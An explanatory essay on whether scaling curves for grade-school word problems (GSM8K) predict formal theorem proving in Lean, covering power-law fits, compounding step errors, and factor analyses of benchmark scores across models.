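# Whether Scaling Curves on One Kind of Task Predict Performance on Another, from Grade-School Arithmetic to Theorem Proving

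## What a scaling curve shows and what the question asks

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to improve, often smoothly, as developers make them larger and train them on more text. A scaling curve is a plot of this improvement, or a formula fitted to it. It relates the model's error or test score to the model's size, the amount of training text or the computing power used in training. Developers fit these curves to the results of small models to forecast what a large one will do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) argues that developers can make better decisions about safety and release if they know roughly what a model will be able to do before they train it.

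Most scaling curves describe performance on one kind of task, and it is much less clear how well they predict performance on another. Suppose a developer trains three models, each with ten times the computing power of the last, and their scores on grade-school word problems rise from 20 percent to 50 and then to 80. How much do those scores reveal about how well these models, or the next one, can prove theorems? Both tasks are mathematical and require several correct steps in a row, which might suggest that progress on one predicts progress on the other.

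### Loss, accuracy and the power law

A language model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them to improve the model's predictions of the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a body of text. Training loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens in the data set. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent for the right token, and a loss of 1 to about 37 percent. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

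A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right. Loss gives partial credit for every token, while accuracy usually counts each answer as simply right or wrong. Two benchmarks from 2021 come up often in this subject. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, with 1,319 in its test set, and MATH consists of high-school competition problems with short final answers.

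The standard formula for loss is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

- L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute one spent, because text is partly unpredictable.
- a is a positive constant that sets the size of the removable part of the loss.
- b is a positive exponent that sets how fast the removable part shrinks as compute grows.

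Many different models can use the same amount of compute, from large ones trained briefly to small ones trained for longer. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) follows the common practice of fitting the formula to the lowest loss at each level of compute.

The exponent b is small. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted one set of training runs in two ways and got b = 0.065 with a floor of about 0.99, and b = 0.044 with no floor. With the first value, ten times the compute removes 14 percent of the removable loss, and halving the removable loss takes about 43,000 times the compute. With the second value, halving the loss takes about 7 million times the compute. A long extrapolation therefore depends heavily on whether the fit includes a floor, which the data barely settle. A single exponent also did not describe the whole range well,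 because the curve was steeper among small models (0.115) than among large ones (0.032). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model, not a theorem. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers also tend to fit the law under controlled conditions, with the same architecture and training data throughout.

Curves for benchmark scores can take the same form. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) fitted a power law with a floor to the negative logarithm of GSM8K scores. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For a single attempt at each question, the fitted floor was about 2, which puts a ceiling on the score near 14 percent. Two years earlier, OpenAI had reported 92 percent for GPT-4, whose training data included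 some GSM8K training problems. The ceiling therefore applies to Pythia models and their training text, not to language models in general.

### A word problem and a theorem

Here is a GSM8K problem, slightly reworded, from the paper that introduced the benchmark, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*:

> Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many cookies does each person get?

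Four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen, 8 dozen make 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. A solver has to understand the sentences, know that a dozen is twelve, and do three small calculations in the right order. GSM8K problems take between two and eight such steps.

The theorem below is that if a whole number n is even, then so is m times n. An informal proof is ordinary prose that a reader judges, and here it takes one line: n is some number k added to itself, so mn is mk added to itself. A formal proof is code that a program called a proof checker accepts or rejects. The one below is written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and uses Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.

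```lean
import Mathlib

theorem even_product (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h   -- hk says that n = k + k
  use m * k             -- now show m * n = m * k + m * k
  rw [hk]               -- replace n by k + k
  ring                  -- finish by routine algebra
```

The statement is given in full, and the task is to write the four lines after "by" that prove it, not to find a number. The writer has to know how Mathlib defines "even", which command unpacks that definition, and which one finishes the algebra. The Lean project's own textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, describes the standard as very high, since every inference needs a justification from earlier definitions and theorems, down to the axioms. Commands such as "ring" fill in much of that detail automatically. For harder theorems the writer relies on the library, which holds about 283,000 theorems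 and 135,000 definitions according to the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean*. Finding the right one by name is a separate skill that cookie problems don't exercise.

The tasks differ as much in scoring as in the work they require. On GSM8K, a grader compares the final number with the reference answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning earns full marks, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge. MATH is also scored on the final answer. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had models put that answer in a marked box and checked it for an exact match, after allowing for equivalent ways of writing it.

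*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of theorems from mathematical analysis, accepts a Lean proof only if it meets three conditions. The code must compile without errors, it must not contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and it must leave the theorem statement unchanged, since otherwise the model could prove something easier. Models can rarely pass these checks by luck. But a proof with the right idea and one misremembered lemma name scores zero, which is one reason models can do clearly better on the same problems in prose than in Lean.

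### Extrapolation, correlation and transfer

The claim that progress on word problems "predicts" progress on proofs may mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

Extrapolation is the claim that a scaling curve predicts performance on the same task at larger scale. One can test it by fitting the curve to small models, training a large one and comparing the result with the prediction. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute to predict its final loss and its pass rate on part of a benchmark of short Python programs. Both predictions were close. However, naive extrapolations from early results on GSM8K and MATH had implied that models would need 10^16 and 10^35 parameters, respectively, to reach scores that far smaller models have since passed. Even perfect extrapolation on word problems would not show whether the curve predicts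 performance on theorem proving, because the curve is not fitted to any theorem-proving results.

Correlation is the claim that, across a collection of models, scores on one task predict scores on another. The evidence is a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A strong correlation can come entirely from a common cause, as shoe size and vocabulary both rise with age among schoolchildren. The correlation can also fail for models with an unusual training history. In the results of Pu and colleagues, Nemotron-3-Nano, a model of 30 billion parameters, proved 2.1 percent of the undergraduate theorems at the first attempt, against 0.9 percent for Qwen3.5-397B, a general model about thirteen times its size. The small model's developers had trained it on a large number of Lean proofs. These are low scores on a hundred theorems, so the exact ratio means little, but the order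 is the reverse of what size alone would predict.

Transfer means that training on one task causes a change in performance on another. A proper test compares two copies of the same model, one with the extra training and one without. An early result from Hendrycks and colleagues points towards transfer. They trained a model of 0.1 billion parameters on millions of textbook-style exercises, and it did about as well on competition problems as a model 130 times larger without that training. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because both models scored between 5 and 6 percent, and they came from different families (GPT-2 and GPT-3), so the exercises were not the only difference between them.

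Some of these claims can be true when others are false. Suppose a company doubles its stock of word problems and Lean proofs with every new model. Scores on both tasks rise along smooth curves, so extrapolation works, and the two scores correlate almost perfectly across the company's models. Yet practice on word problems may do nothing for proofs. In that case, if the company stops buying Lean proofs, word-problem scores will keep rising while proof scores flatten, and predictions of proof scores based on word-problem scores will be too high.

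Predicting theorem-proving performance from performance on word problems relies on a correlation between the two. A correlation found in past models is a safe guide to future ones only if its cause persists, whether that cause is transfer between the tasks, a shared underlying ability, or developers' habit of putting resources into both at once.

### Why one skill produces curves of different shapes

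Even if word problems and proofs drew on exactly the same skill, their scaling curves could look very different because the tasks differ in length.

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps. The probability that it gets all n steps right is p^n. If a single wrong step makes the final answer wrong, this is also the model's success rate on the task.

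| Success at each step (p) | 5-step task | 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 95% |

Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the success rate from 77 to 95 percent on the short task and from 8 to 61 percent on the long one. In the next row, the short task has almost no room left to improve, while the long one gains another 34 points. Someone who tracked only the short task would therefore see steady progress and then a plateau, while someone who tracked only the long one would see years of little progress and then a large jump.

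Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate that with per-step accuracy p, a task can reach ln(s)/ln(p) steps before the success rate drops to s. For a 50% success rate, that is about 14 steps at p = 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Cutting the error rate tenfold allows a task about ten times as long, so small gains on short benchmarks may matter more than they appear to.

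The same reasoning connects accuracy to loss. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain abilities that seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size. If the loss per token is L, the probability of the right token is e^(−L), and the probability of an answer with n right tokens is e^(−nL). Even if L falls smoothly, the success rate for large n stays near zero until L falls to about 1/n, and then climbs steeply. They checked this on multiplication and addition with models of the GPT-3 family. Performance on longer answers jumped when they scored whole answers as right or wrong, but improved gradually when they counted wrong digits in the same outputs.

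Some bends in scaling curves remain even under a continuous metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct option on two multiple-choice exams and found no improvement until training loss fell below a threshold.

The number of attempts also affects the curve. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that proves a theorem in 8 percent of single attempts has about a 49 percent chance of proving it at least once in eight. When Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem from one to 10,000, using the same GSM8K problems and the same models, the exponent of the fitted curve rose from about 0.12 to 0.38, and the curve no longer had a floor.

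All of this is consistent with prediction across tasks. If both tasks consisted of the same steps, with the same success rate p per step, the 50-step success rate would be exactly the 5-step rate raised to the tenth power. Even then the forecast would be rough. A score of 95 percent on 1,319 questions has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, and raising it to the tenth power gives a range from 53 to 68 percent. The more serious doubt is whether the steps are the same. "Multiply 8 by 12" and "find the Mathlib lemma that closes this goal" may have quite different values of p, and those values may respond to quite different training.

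### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula p^n assumes that each step succeeds independently with the same probability p and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Real models violate both assumptions, and the two violations bias the formula's estimate in opposite directions.

A model's earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes by turn 15. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, that share would not have dropped below half until turn 69. Accuracy declined partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because of the earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, later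 accuracy fell further, even in larger models. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this second effect.

The success rate can also be far higher than p^n. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9 percent of the tasks when given them singly, which implies a success rate of about 35 percent on chains of 20, but it completed 72.7 percent of those chains. Some of the gap is an artefact, since the grader checked the end of each chain and only some of the steps before it. Wan and colleagues also suggest that failures bunch together, because a model that copes with the early part of a chain tends to cope with the rest. For example, a model that never errs on nine problems in ten and gets each step of the tenth right half the time has an average p of 0.95. It solves 90 percent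 of 50-step problems, while p^n predicts 8 percent.

Models can now sometimes correct their own errors, although Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they had no mechanism for doing so. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in half-finished solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems and found that every model tested could sometimes recover, though all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. If a model catches and fixes a share r of its errors, and the corrected errors don't affect later steps, then p in the formula becomes p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, that comes to 0.99, which raises the success rate on a 50-step task from 8 to 61 percent without any gain in first-try accuracy.

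*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which success over long runs depends mainly on how often a system detects its errors and recovers. It also cites 2,518 recorded runs in which AI agents rarely caught their own mistakes. Errors are easier to catch in formal proof, at least when a model is allowed to revise its work, because Lean reports the line where a proof fails, while a word problem gives no such signal. Two models with the same GSM8K score could therefore differ considerably at theorem proving just because one uses error messages better.

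Researchers can agree on these calculations and still disagree about how well a scaling curve for word problems predicts performance on proofs. Some think a single general capability drives scores on nearly every task, so a model's improvement on word problems is also a noisy measure of its improvement on theorem proving. Others think performance on each kind of task improves mainly when developers work on that task directly, with its own data and training, so a word-problem curve is informative mainly about word problems. A third view, from engineering, is that any fitted curve can be trusted only while the conditions that produced it stay much the same.

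## The view that one general capability drives progress on all tasks

Developers used to build a separate language system for each task, such as translating, summarising or judging whether a review was favourable. Large language models then outperformed many of those systems after being trained only to predict the next token of ordinary web text, and they improved at one task after another as they got larger.

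Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from a research group that tracks progress in AI, uses this episode to illustrate what it calls a "deep" world. In such a world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, offers a reason why training on text might work this way. People produce text by arguing, calculating and recalling facts, so a model that predicts text better also models the results of that thinking better. Being able to add helps a model predict the last line of a worked sum, just as being able to follow the earlier lines of a proof helps it predict the next one. The same training loss covers both tasks, and a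 model may reduce it most easily by learning skills useful for both, such as keeping track of what each symbol stands for.

On this view, a model's GSM8K score and its theorem-proving score are both noisy measurements of one general ability. Proofs may be far harder than word problems, and proof scores may start to rise much later, as long as the same ability drives both scores. Someone who knew how general ability maps to scores on each benchmark could then convert one curve into the other. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, relies on this assumption.

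### How to extract a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on quite different mental tests correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). He explained it with a single hidden variable, general intelligence or g. To apply Spearman's statistical method to AI, researchers treat models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

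To look for a general factor, researchers start with a table of scores by model and benchmark. They rescale each benchmark's column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so a table with k benchmarks has a total variance of k. They then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model when the squared weights must add up to 1. If all its weights are positive and it accounts for most of the total variance, it is a candidate for a general factor.

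The calculation is short when every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r. By symmetry, each benchmark gets the same weight, 1/√k. The variance of the weighted sum is then 1 + (k − 1)r, and its share of the total is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five benchmarks and r = 0.73, the share is 3.92/5, or 78 percent. The other four components get about 5 percent each.

| Correlation between every pair | 5 benchmarks | 12 benchmarks | 40 benchmarks |
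|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8% | 2.5% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 54% | 51% |
| 0.73 | 78% | 75% | 74% |

As the number of benchmarks grows, the share approaches r, the average correlation. A finding that one component accounts for 78 percent of the variance therefore mostly restates that correlation and adds no independent evidence of a shared ability. With few benchmarks, the share also overstates the correlation, since five unrelated benchmarks would still give 20 percent.

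Many studies instead use factor analysis, which allows for noise in each benchmark. It models a standardised score as λf + e, where f is the model's general factor, λ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly its scores follow the factor) and e is the part specific to that benchmark. If two benchmarks share only f, their correlation is the product of their loadings. In the example above, each loading would be √0.73, or 0.85, and the factor would account for 73 percent of the variance. The principal component reaches 78 percent because it includes some of the noise, so percentages from the two methods are not quite comparable.

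Researchers also need a rule for how many factors to keep. A common one, parallel analysis, repeats the calculation on tables of random numbers with the same shape as the data and keeps only the factors that are larger than nearly all their random counterparts.

### The evidence from tables of scores

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied factor analysis to the scores of open models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The journal version, published in 2024, uses scores from 8 March 2024. They started with 3,862 models and discarded near-copies, leaving 591. Two looser selections, with 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave much the same results.

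The twelve tests were GSM8K, two tests of common sense and reading, and nine sets of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. Among people, mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance. Part of the difference arises because models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, which makes their scores less noisy. On the six shortest tests, the mean correlation fell to 0.63.

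Scores on GSM8K's word problems correlated at 0.80 with scores on a set of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions, at 0.75 with health questions and at only 0.62 with a set of elementary mathematics questions. The elementary set had 51 questions, so its scores were noisy. The standard correction for noise raises the correlation with GSM8K to about 0.72 for elementary mathematics and about 0.77 for health. A model's GSM8K score therefore predicted its knowledge of health about as well as it predicted its ability in elementary mathematics, as one would expect if all three mainly reflected a general ability.

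However, a model with only one factor fitted poorly, so Ilić and Gignac had to add a second factor for knowledge and reading, and allowances for three pairs of especially similar tests. The battery was also narrow, because nine of its twelve tests came from one exam.

Newer models and harder tests show a similar pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, using data from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmarks covered science, coding, competition mathematics, long documents and the use of software tools. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. Competition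 mathematics loaded at 0.87 and tasks on a computer's command line at 0.83, which implies a correlation of about 0.7 between two kinds of work with little obvious in common.

Epoch AI took a simpler approach and compared how benchmarks rank models, without fitting a factor. Across 15 benchmarks, with models from as late as 2025, the median rank correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories, a surprisingly small difference. Epoch AI reads this as a sign of a common factor behind AI capabilities. Some of the individual correlations are very uncertain, though, because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.4 to 0.98.

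The size of the general factor also varies with the data analyzed. Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the broader data behind its index, with missing scores filled in by estimates, and the first component accounted for only about half of the variance. Krakauer reports that the first component's share has fallen among recent models. In *AI Cartography*, however, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and concluded that current reporting practice understates how strongly benchmarks are related.

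Even a correlation of 0.73 leaves a lot of room for error in a single forecast. If word-problem and proof scores correlated that strongly, word-problem scores would account for 53 percent of the variance in proof scores. Knowing a model's word-problem score would reduce the typical error in guessing its proof score by about a third, compared with guessing the average.

### Newer models are better at everything

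A table that includes both old and new models will show strong correlations almost regardless of what the benchmarks measure. Krakauer points out that early models do badly on nearly every benchmark and later ones do well, so scores on any two benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI raises the same problem with its own matrix. Its METR Time Horizons benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, also in the matrix, covers only models released since December 2024, so its scores can more easily diverge from those on other benchmarks.

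Partial correlation is the usual way to check for this. It measures how strongly two scores correlate once one has removed the part of each that follows release date. If x is the word-problem score, y the proof score and t the release date, the formula is

r(xy given t) = (r(xy) − r(xt) · r(yt)) / √((1 − r(xt)²)(1 − r(yt)²))

As an invented example, suppose the two scores correlate at 0.80, word-problem scores correlate with release date at 0.90, and proof scores correlate with release date at 0.85. The numerator is 0.80 − 0.765 = 0.035 and the denominator is about 0.23, so the partial correlation is about 0.15. Nearly all of the 0.80 correlation is due to both scores rising with release date. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. If the two scores had correlated at 0.85, the partial correlation would have been 0.37.

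In real benchmark scores, parallel analysis still finds exactly one factor after the trend with release date is removed. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The main sample was 96 configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) with complete results on 12 benchmarks. The first of three extracted factors accounted for 74.5 percent of their combined variance, and this share fell to 59.6 percent after Zhu removed the release-date trend from every benchmark. With only one configuration per model, it fell from 90 to 66 percent. These estimates are rough. In the main sample, the 95 percent interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points.

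Release date accounted for about half of the variance in the leading factor, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. The benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.79 on average. If each benchmark also correlated with release date at 0.7, the formula above would give a partial correlation of about 0.6 between two typical benchmarks. This is a rough estimate, but it is well above 0.15.

Zhu also ran a test that bears on the objection, predicting held-back scores on four benchmarks of work-like tasks, such as professional assignments and banking workflows. Release timing and scale accounted for 46 percent of the variance in those scores, while a simple average of the other 11 benchmarks accounted for 77 percent. Those 11 included the other work-like benchmarks, which made prediction easier, but the average clearly carried information that release timing did not.

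The objection has less force against Ilić and Gignac's result, because the middle half of their models reached the leaderboard within about 100 days of one another. But their models ranged in size from about 0.1 billion parameters to more than 80 billion. Size could produce the same pattern as release date, with larger models doing better on every task.

### Scale as the shared cause

Proponents of the general-capability view can accept this point about size and use it to support their view. Later models score higher because they have more compute, more data and better training methods. If those things raise a general ability, then holding release date fixed also removes part of that ability from the comparison. It would be like testing whether general fitness links people's running and swimming times after controlling for how many hours they exercise. Zhu similarly notes that the component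 that follows release date contains real progress.

The clearest evidence that scale improves performance comes from models that differ in little besides size. Ilić and Gignac cite tests of PaLM 2, a Google model, in which researchers varied its size from 3.9 to 16.1 billion parameters and measured performance on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size, though not in a straight line on every test. Differences in when the models were built or in the developer's priorities can't easily explain this improvement.

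Across models from many developers, the link is looser. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated with parameter count at 0.54. Scores on the factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Kearns studied 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, including logical deduction, detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between puzzles was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count predicted.

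Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects model size. The figures support a weaker claim, since three quarters of the average correlation remained after adjusting for size, and size accounted for a little under half of the variance in the dominant factor. Some of the remaining variance may still be due to scale, because parameter count ignores the amount of training text, and some may be due to better data or methods that help with many tasks at once.

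A shared cause also does not imply a shared skill. More parameters might improve hundreds of separate skills at once, much as a bigger library has more books on both cookery and law. Krakauer separates the statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes, from the claim that a single ability causes it. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered a rival explanation by showing that a general factor can arise simply because different tests draw on overlapping sets of abilities.

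Suppose a model has N small, independent skills, all equally important, and each benchmark draws on a random fraction q of them. Each benchmark then uses qN skills, and any two share about q²N, so their scores correlate at about q²N/qN = q. If each benchmark draws on 73 percent of the skills, the average correlation is about 0.73, even though the model has no general ability. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities start out separate and become correlated because growth in one helps the others grow.

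These explanations fit the same tables, but they lead to different predictions for a new benchmark. If a single ability drives everything, a new reasoning test should correlate with the general factor about as strongly as the old ones do. Under Thomson's account, the correlation depends on how many skills the new test shares with the others. Writing a Lean proof requires some skills that other tests rarely use, such as recalling the exact names of Mathlib lemmas. Neither Ilić and Gignac's tests nor the ten that Haznitrama and colleagues used include formal proofs, so their high correlations don't show how strongly proof scores correlate with the general factor.

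### Forecasts that survive the objection

Some forecasts don't depend on which explanation is right. If the next generation of models uses much more compute and a similarly broad mix of data, scores on both word problems and proofs will probably rise. Steady progress on word problems is some evidence that developers are still scaling models this way. A model is also likely to beat one from several years earlier, or one a hundredth of its size, on nearly any benchmark that leaves room for improvement.

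Factor analysis uses standardised scores and Epoch AI's matrix uses ranks, so neither shows how much the percentage of theorems proved will rise. A forecaster would need proof scores from at least a few models to convert general ability into a success rate. Once the models all score near 100 percent on GSM8K, that word-problem benchmark no longer separates them, and the forecaster has to estimate general ability from a harder test.

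The objection applies most strongly to comparisons between models of the same age. If two scores follow a bell-shaped distribution and correlate at r, the model that is better on one benchmark is also better on the other with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That probability is 80 percent at a correlation of 0.80 and 55 percent at the 0.15 left in the invented example. At the 0.6 estimated from Zhu's figures, it is about 70 percent, so predictions from one benchmark to the other are useful for choosing between current models but will often be wrong. These probabilities can be far off for a model with unusual training, such as Nemotron-3-Nano, which was trained on many Lean proofs.

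The correlations are least useful to a developer deciding what to do next. Suppose a company can spend its budget on word problems and wants to know whether proofs will improve too. If one general ability underlies both tasks, they will, provided the training raises that ability and doesn't just teach the question format. But Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmark scores would look much the same if developers had funded progress on each task separately. It also found a weak second component in its data that seems to reflect one company's priorities.

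## The view that each kind of task has to be improved separately

The program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go but could do nothing else. Epoch AI uses it to illustrate a "contingent" world, the opposite of a "deep" world in which one underlying ability governs everything. In a contingent world, a model can have many separate abilities, but developers have to improve each one through completely unrelated work. Scores on very different benchmarks still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

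If each kind of task has to be improved separately, a scaling curve on GSM8K mainly reflects how much work developers have put into word problems, and it can't be used to predict performance on a task that nobody has worked on.

### Why both worlds produce the same table

A simple calculation shows how separate abilities could produce strong correlations. Suppose a model's score on a task depends only on how much its developer spent on that task, and that each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points. Spending on task i is the developer's total budget times the share that goes to that task. On a logarithmic scale, the two add up:

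x_i = b + s_i

- x_i is the logarithm of spending on task i, which determines the score.
- b is the logarithm of the total budget.
- s_i is the logarithm of the share that goes to task i.

If the shares vary independently of the budget and of one another, scores on any two tasks correlate at Var(b) / (Var(b) + Var(s)). Suppose budgets typically differ from the average by a factor of ten and shares by a factor of four. The variances of their base-10 logarithms are then 1 and 0.36, so the correlation is about 0.73. In this example, training on one task does not improve performance on any other, yet the correlation matches the average that Ilić and Gignac found among their twelve tests.

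A factor analysis of these invented scores would find one strong general factor, which is the budget. The equation for a deep world has the same form, with general ability in place of b and each model's particular strengths in place of s_i, so the table alone isn't enough to distinguish the two worlds.

The two explanations differ for tasks outside the table, because general ability carries over to a new task, while a large budget does nothing for a task that receives none of it. They also differ in what happens if money runs short. Epoch AI argues that in a contingent world, where each kind of task has to be improved separately, developers have to pay for every gain on every benchmark, so broad progress continues only while growth and investment fund it.

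### The second component in Epoch AI's data

If developers improve abilities one by one, their different priorities should be at least slightly visible in their models' scores. Epoch AI examined the data behind its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. It kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.

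The first principal component, with about half of the variance, looks like general capability. Its weights are all positive and fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks that make up 80 percent of the total weight, they run from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond down to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the rest were consistent with noise. Seven benchmarks make up over 80 percent of the second component's weight:

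| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Advanced mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from pictures | −0.28 |
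| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model ranks high on this component if, for its general level of ability, it is unusually good at agentic work (carrying out long tasks with software tools) and unusually bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-ranking models were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were OpenAI's GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and connected it to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. Without similar investment in advanced mathematics, Claude models had not become exceptional at it.

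Epoch AI treats this as only a bit of evidence for the contingent world, and the evidence from mathematics is especially weak. FrontierMath Tier 4 has the smallest weight of the seven, and GPT-4o-mini falls at the end that supposedly indicates mathematical strength, although it was weak at advanced mathematics. Estimating missing scores from similar models may also exaggerate how much Claude models resemble each other, since the models most similar to one Claude model are often other Claude models.

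More recent models show that strength in one area need not weaken the other. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The same model scored 65.7 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. These results are consistent with OpenAI having worked to improve each ability separately, but they rule out a fixed conflict between the two.

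### Whether models are becoming more specialised

Krakauer looked for signs of specialisation over time. If developers at first all improved their models by making them larger and training them on more text, and later began to specialise, the general factor should weaken. The data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025, but only 42 percent of the model-benchmark pairs have scores, so each analysis uses far fewer models. One analysis uses GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems.

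| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The first component's share drops to 64 percent with the arrival of reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. But that figure comes from only four models, too few to support much of a conclusion. Even four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of roughly 60 percent on average with a sample this small, because a few random scores often correlate by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible for this period and presents the two-factor pattern only as a description.

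The two middle periods, with seven models each, allow a somewhat better comparison. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark, the first component's share fell from 92 percent in the earlier period to 77 percent in the later one. Parallel analysis still kept exactly one factor in both. The decline is also uncertain, because with seven models an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.05 to 0.96.

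Even a real decline could have a cause other than specialisation. As models approach the top score on a benchmark, the differences between them shrink, while the noise in their scores may not. Suppose general ability accounts for 90 percent of the variance in every score, so that scores correlate at 0.90. If the spread in ability shrinks to 29 percent of its former size and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to 0.43, a drop as large as the one between the second and fourth periods in the table.

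Krakauer's most relevant result for mathematics comes from all 19 models with complete scores on the five benchmarks. On the second component, GSM8K (+0.62) and HumanEval (+0.34) have the opposite sign from MATH (−0.43) and GPQA Diamond (−0.56). Krakauer interprets this as a split between executing procedures and reasoning, and argues that grade-school arithmetic trades off against competition mathematics once the general factor is accounted for. If so, word-problem scores would poorly predict performance on harder mathematics among models of the same general level.

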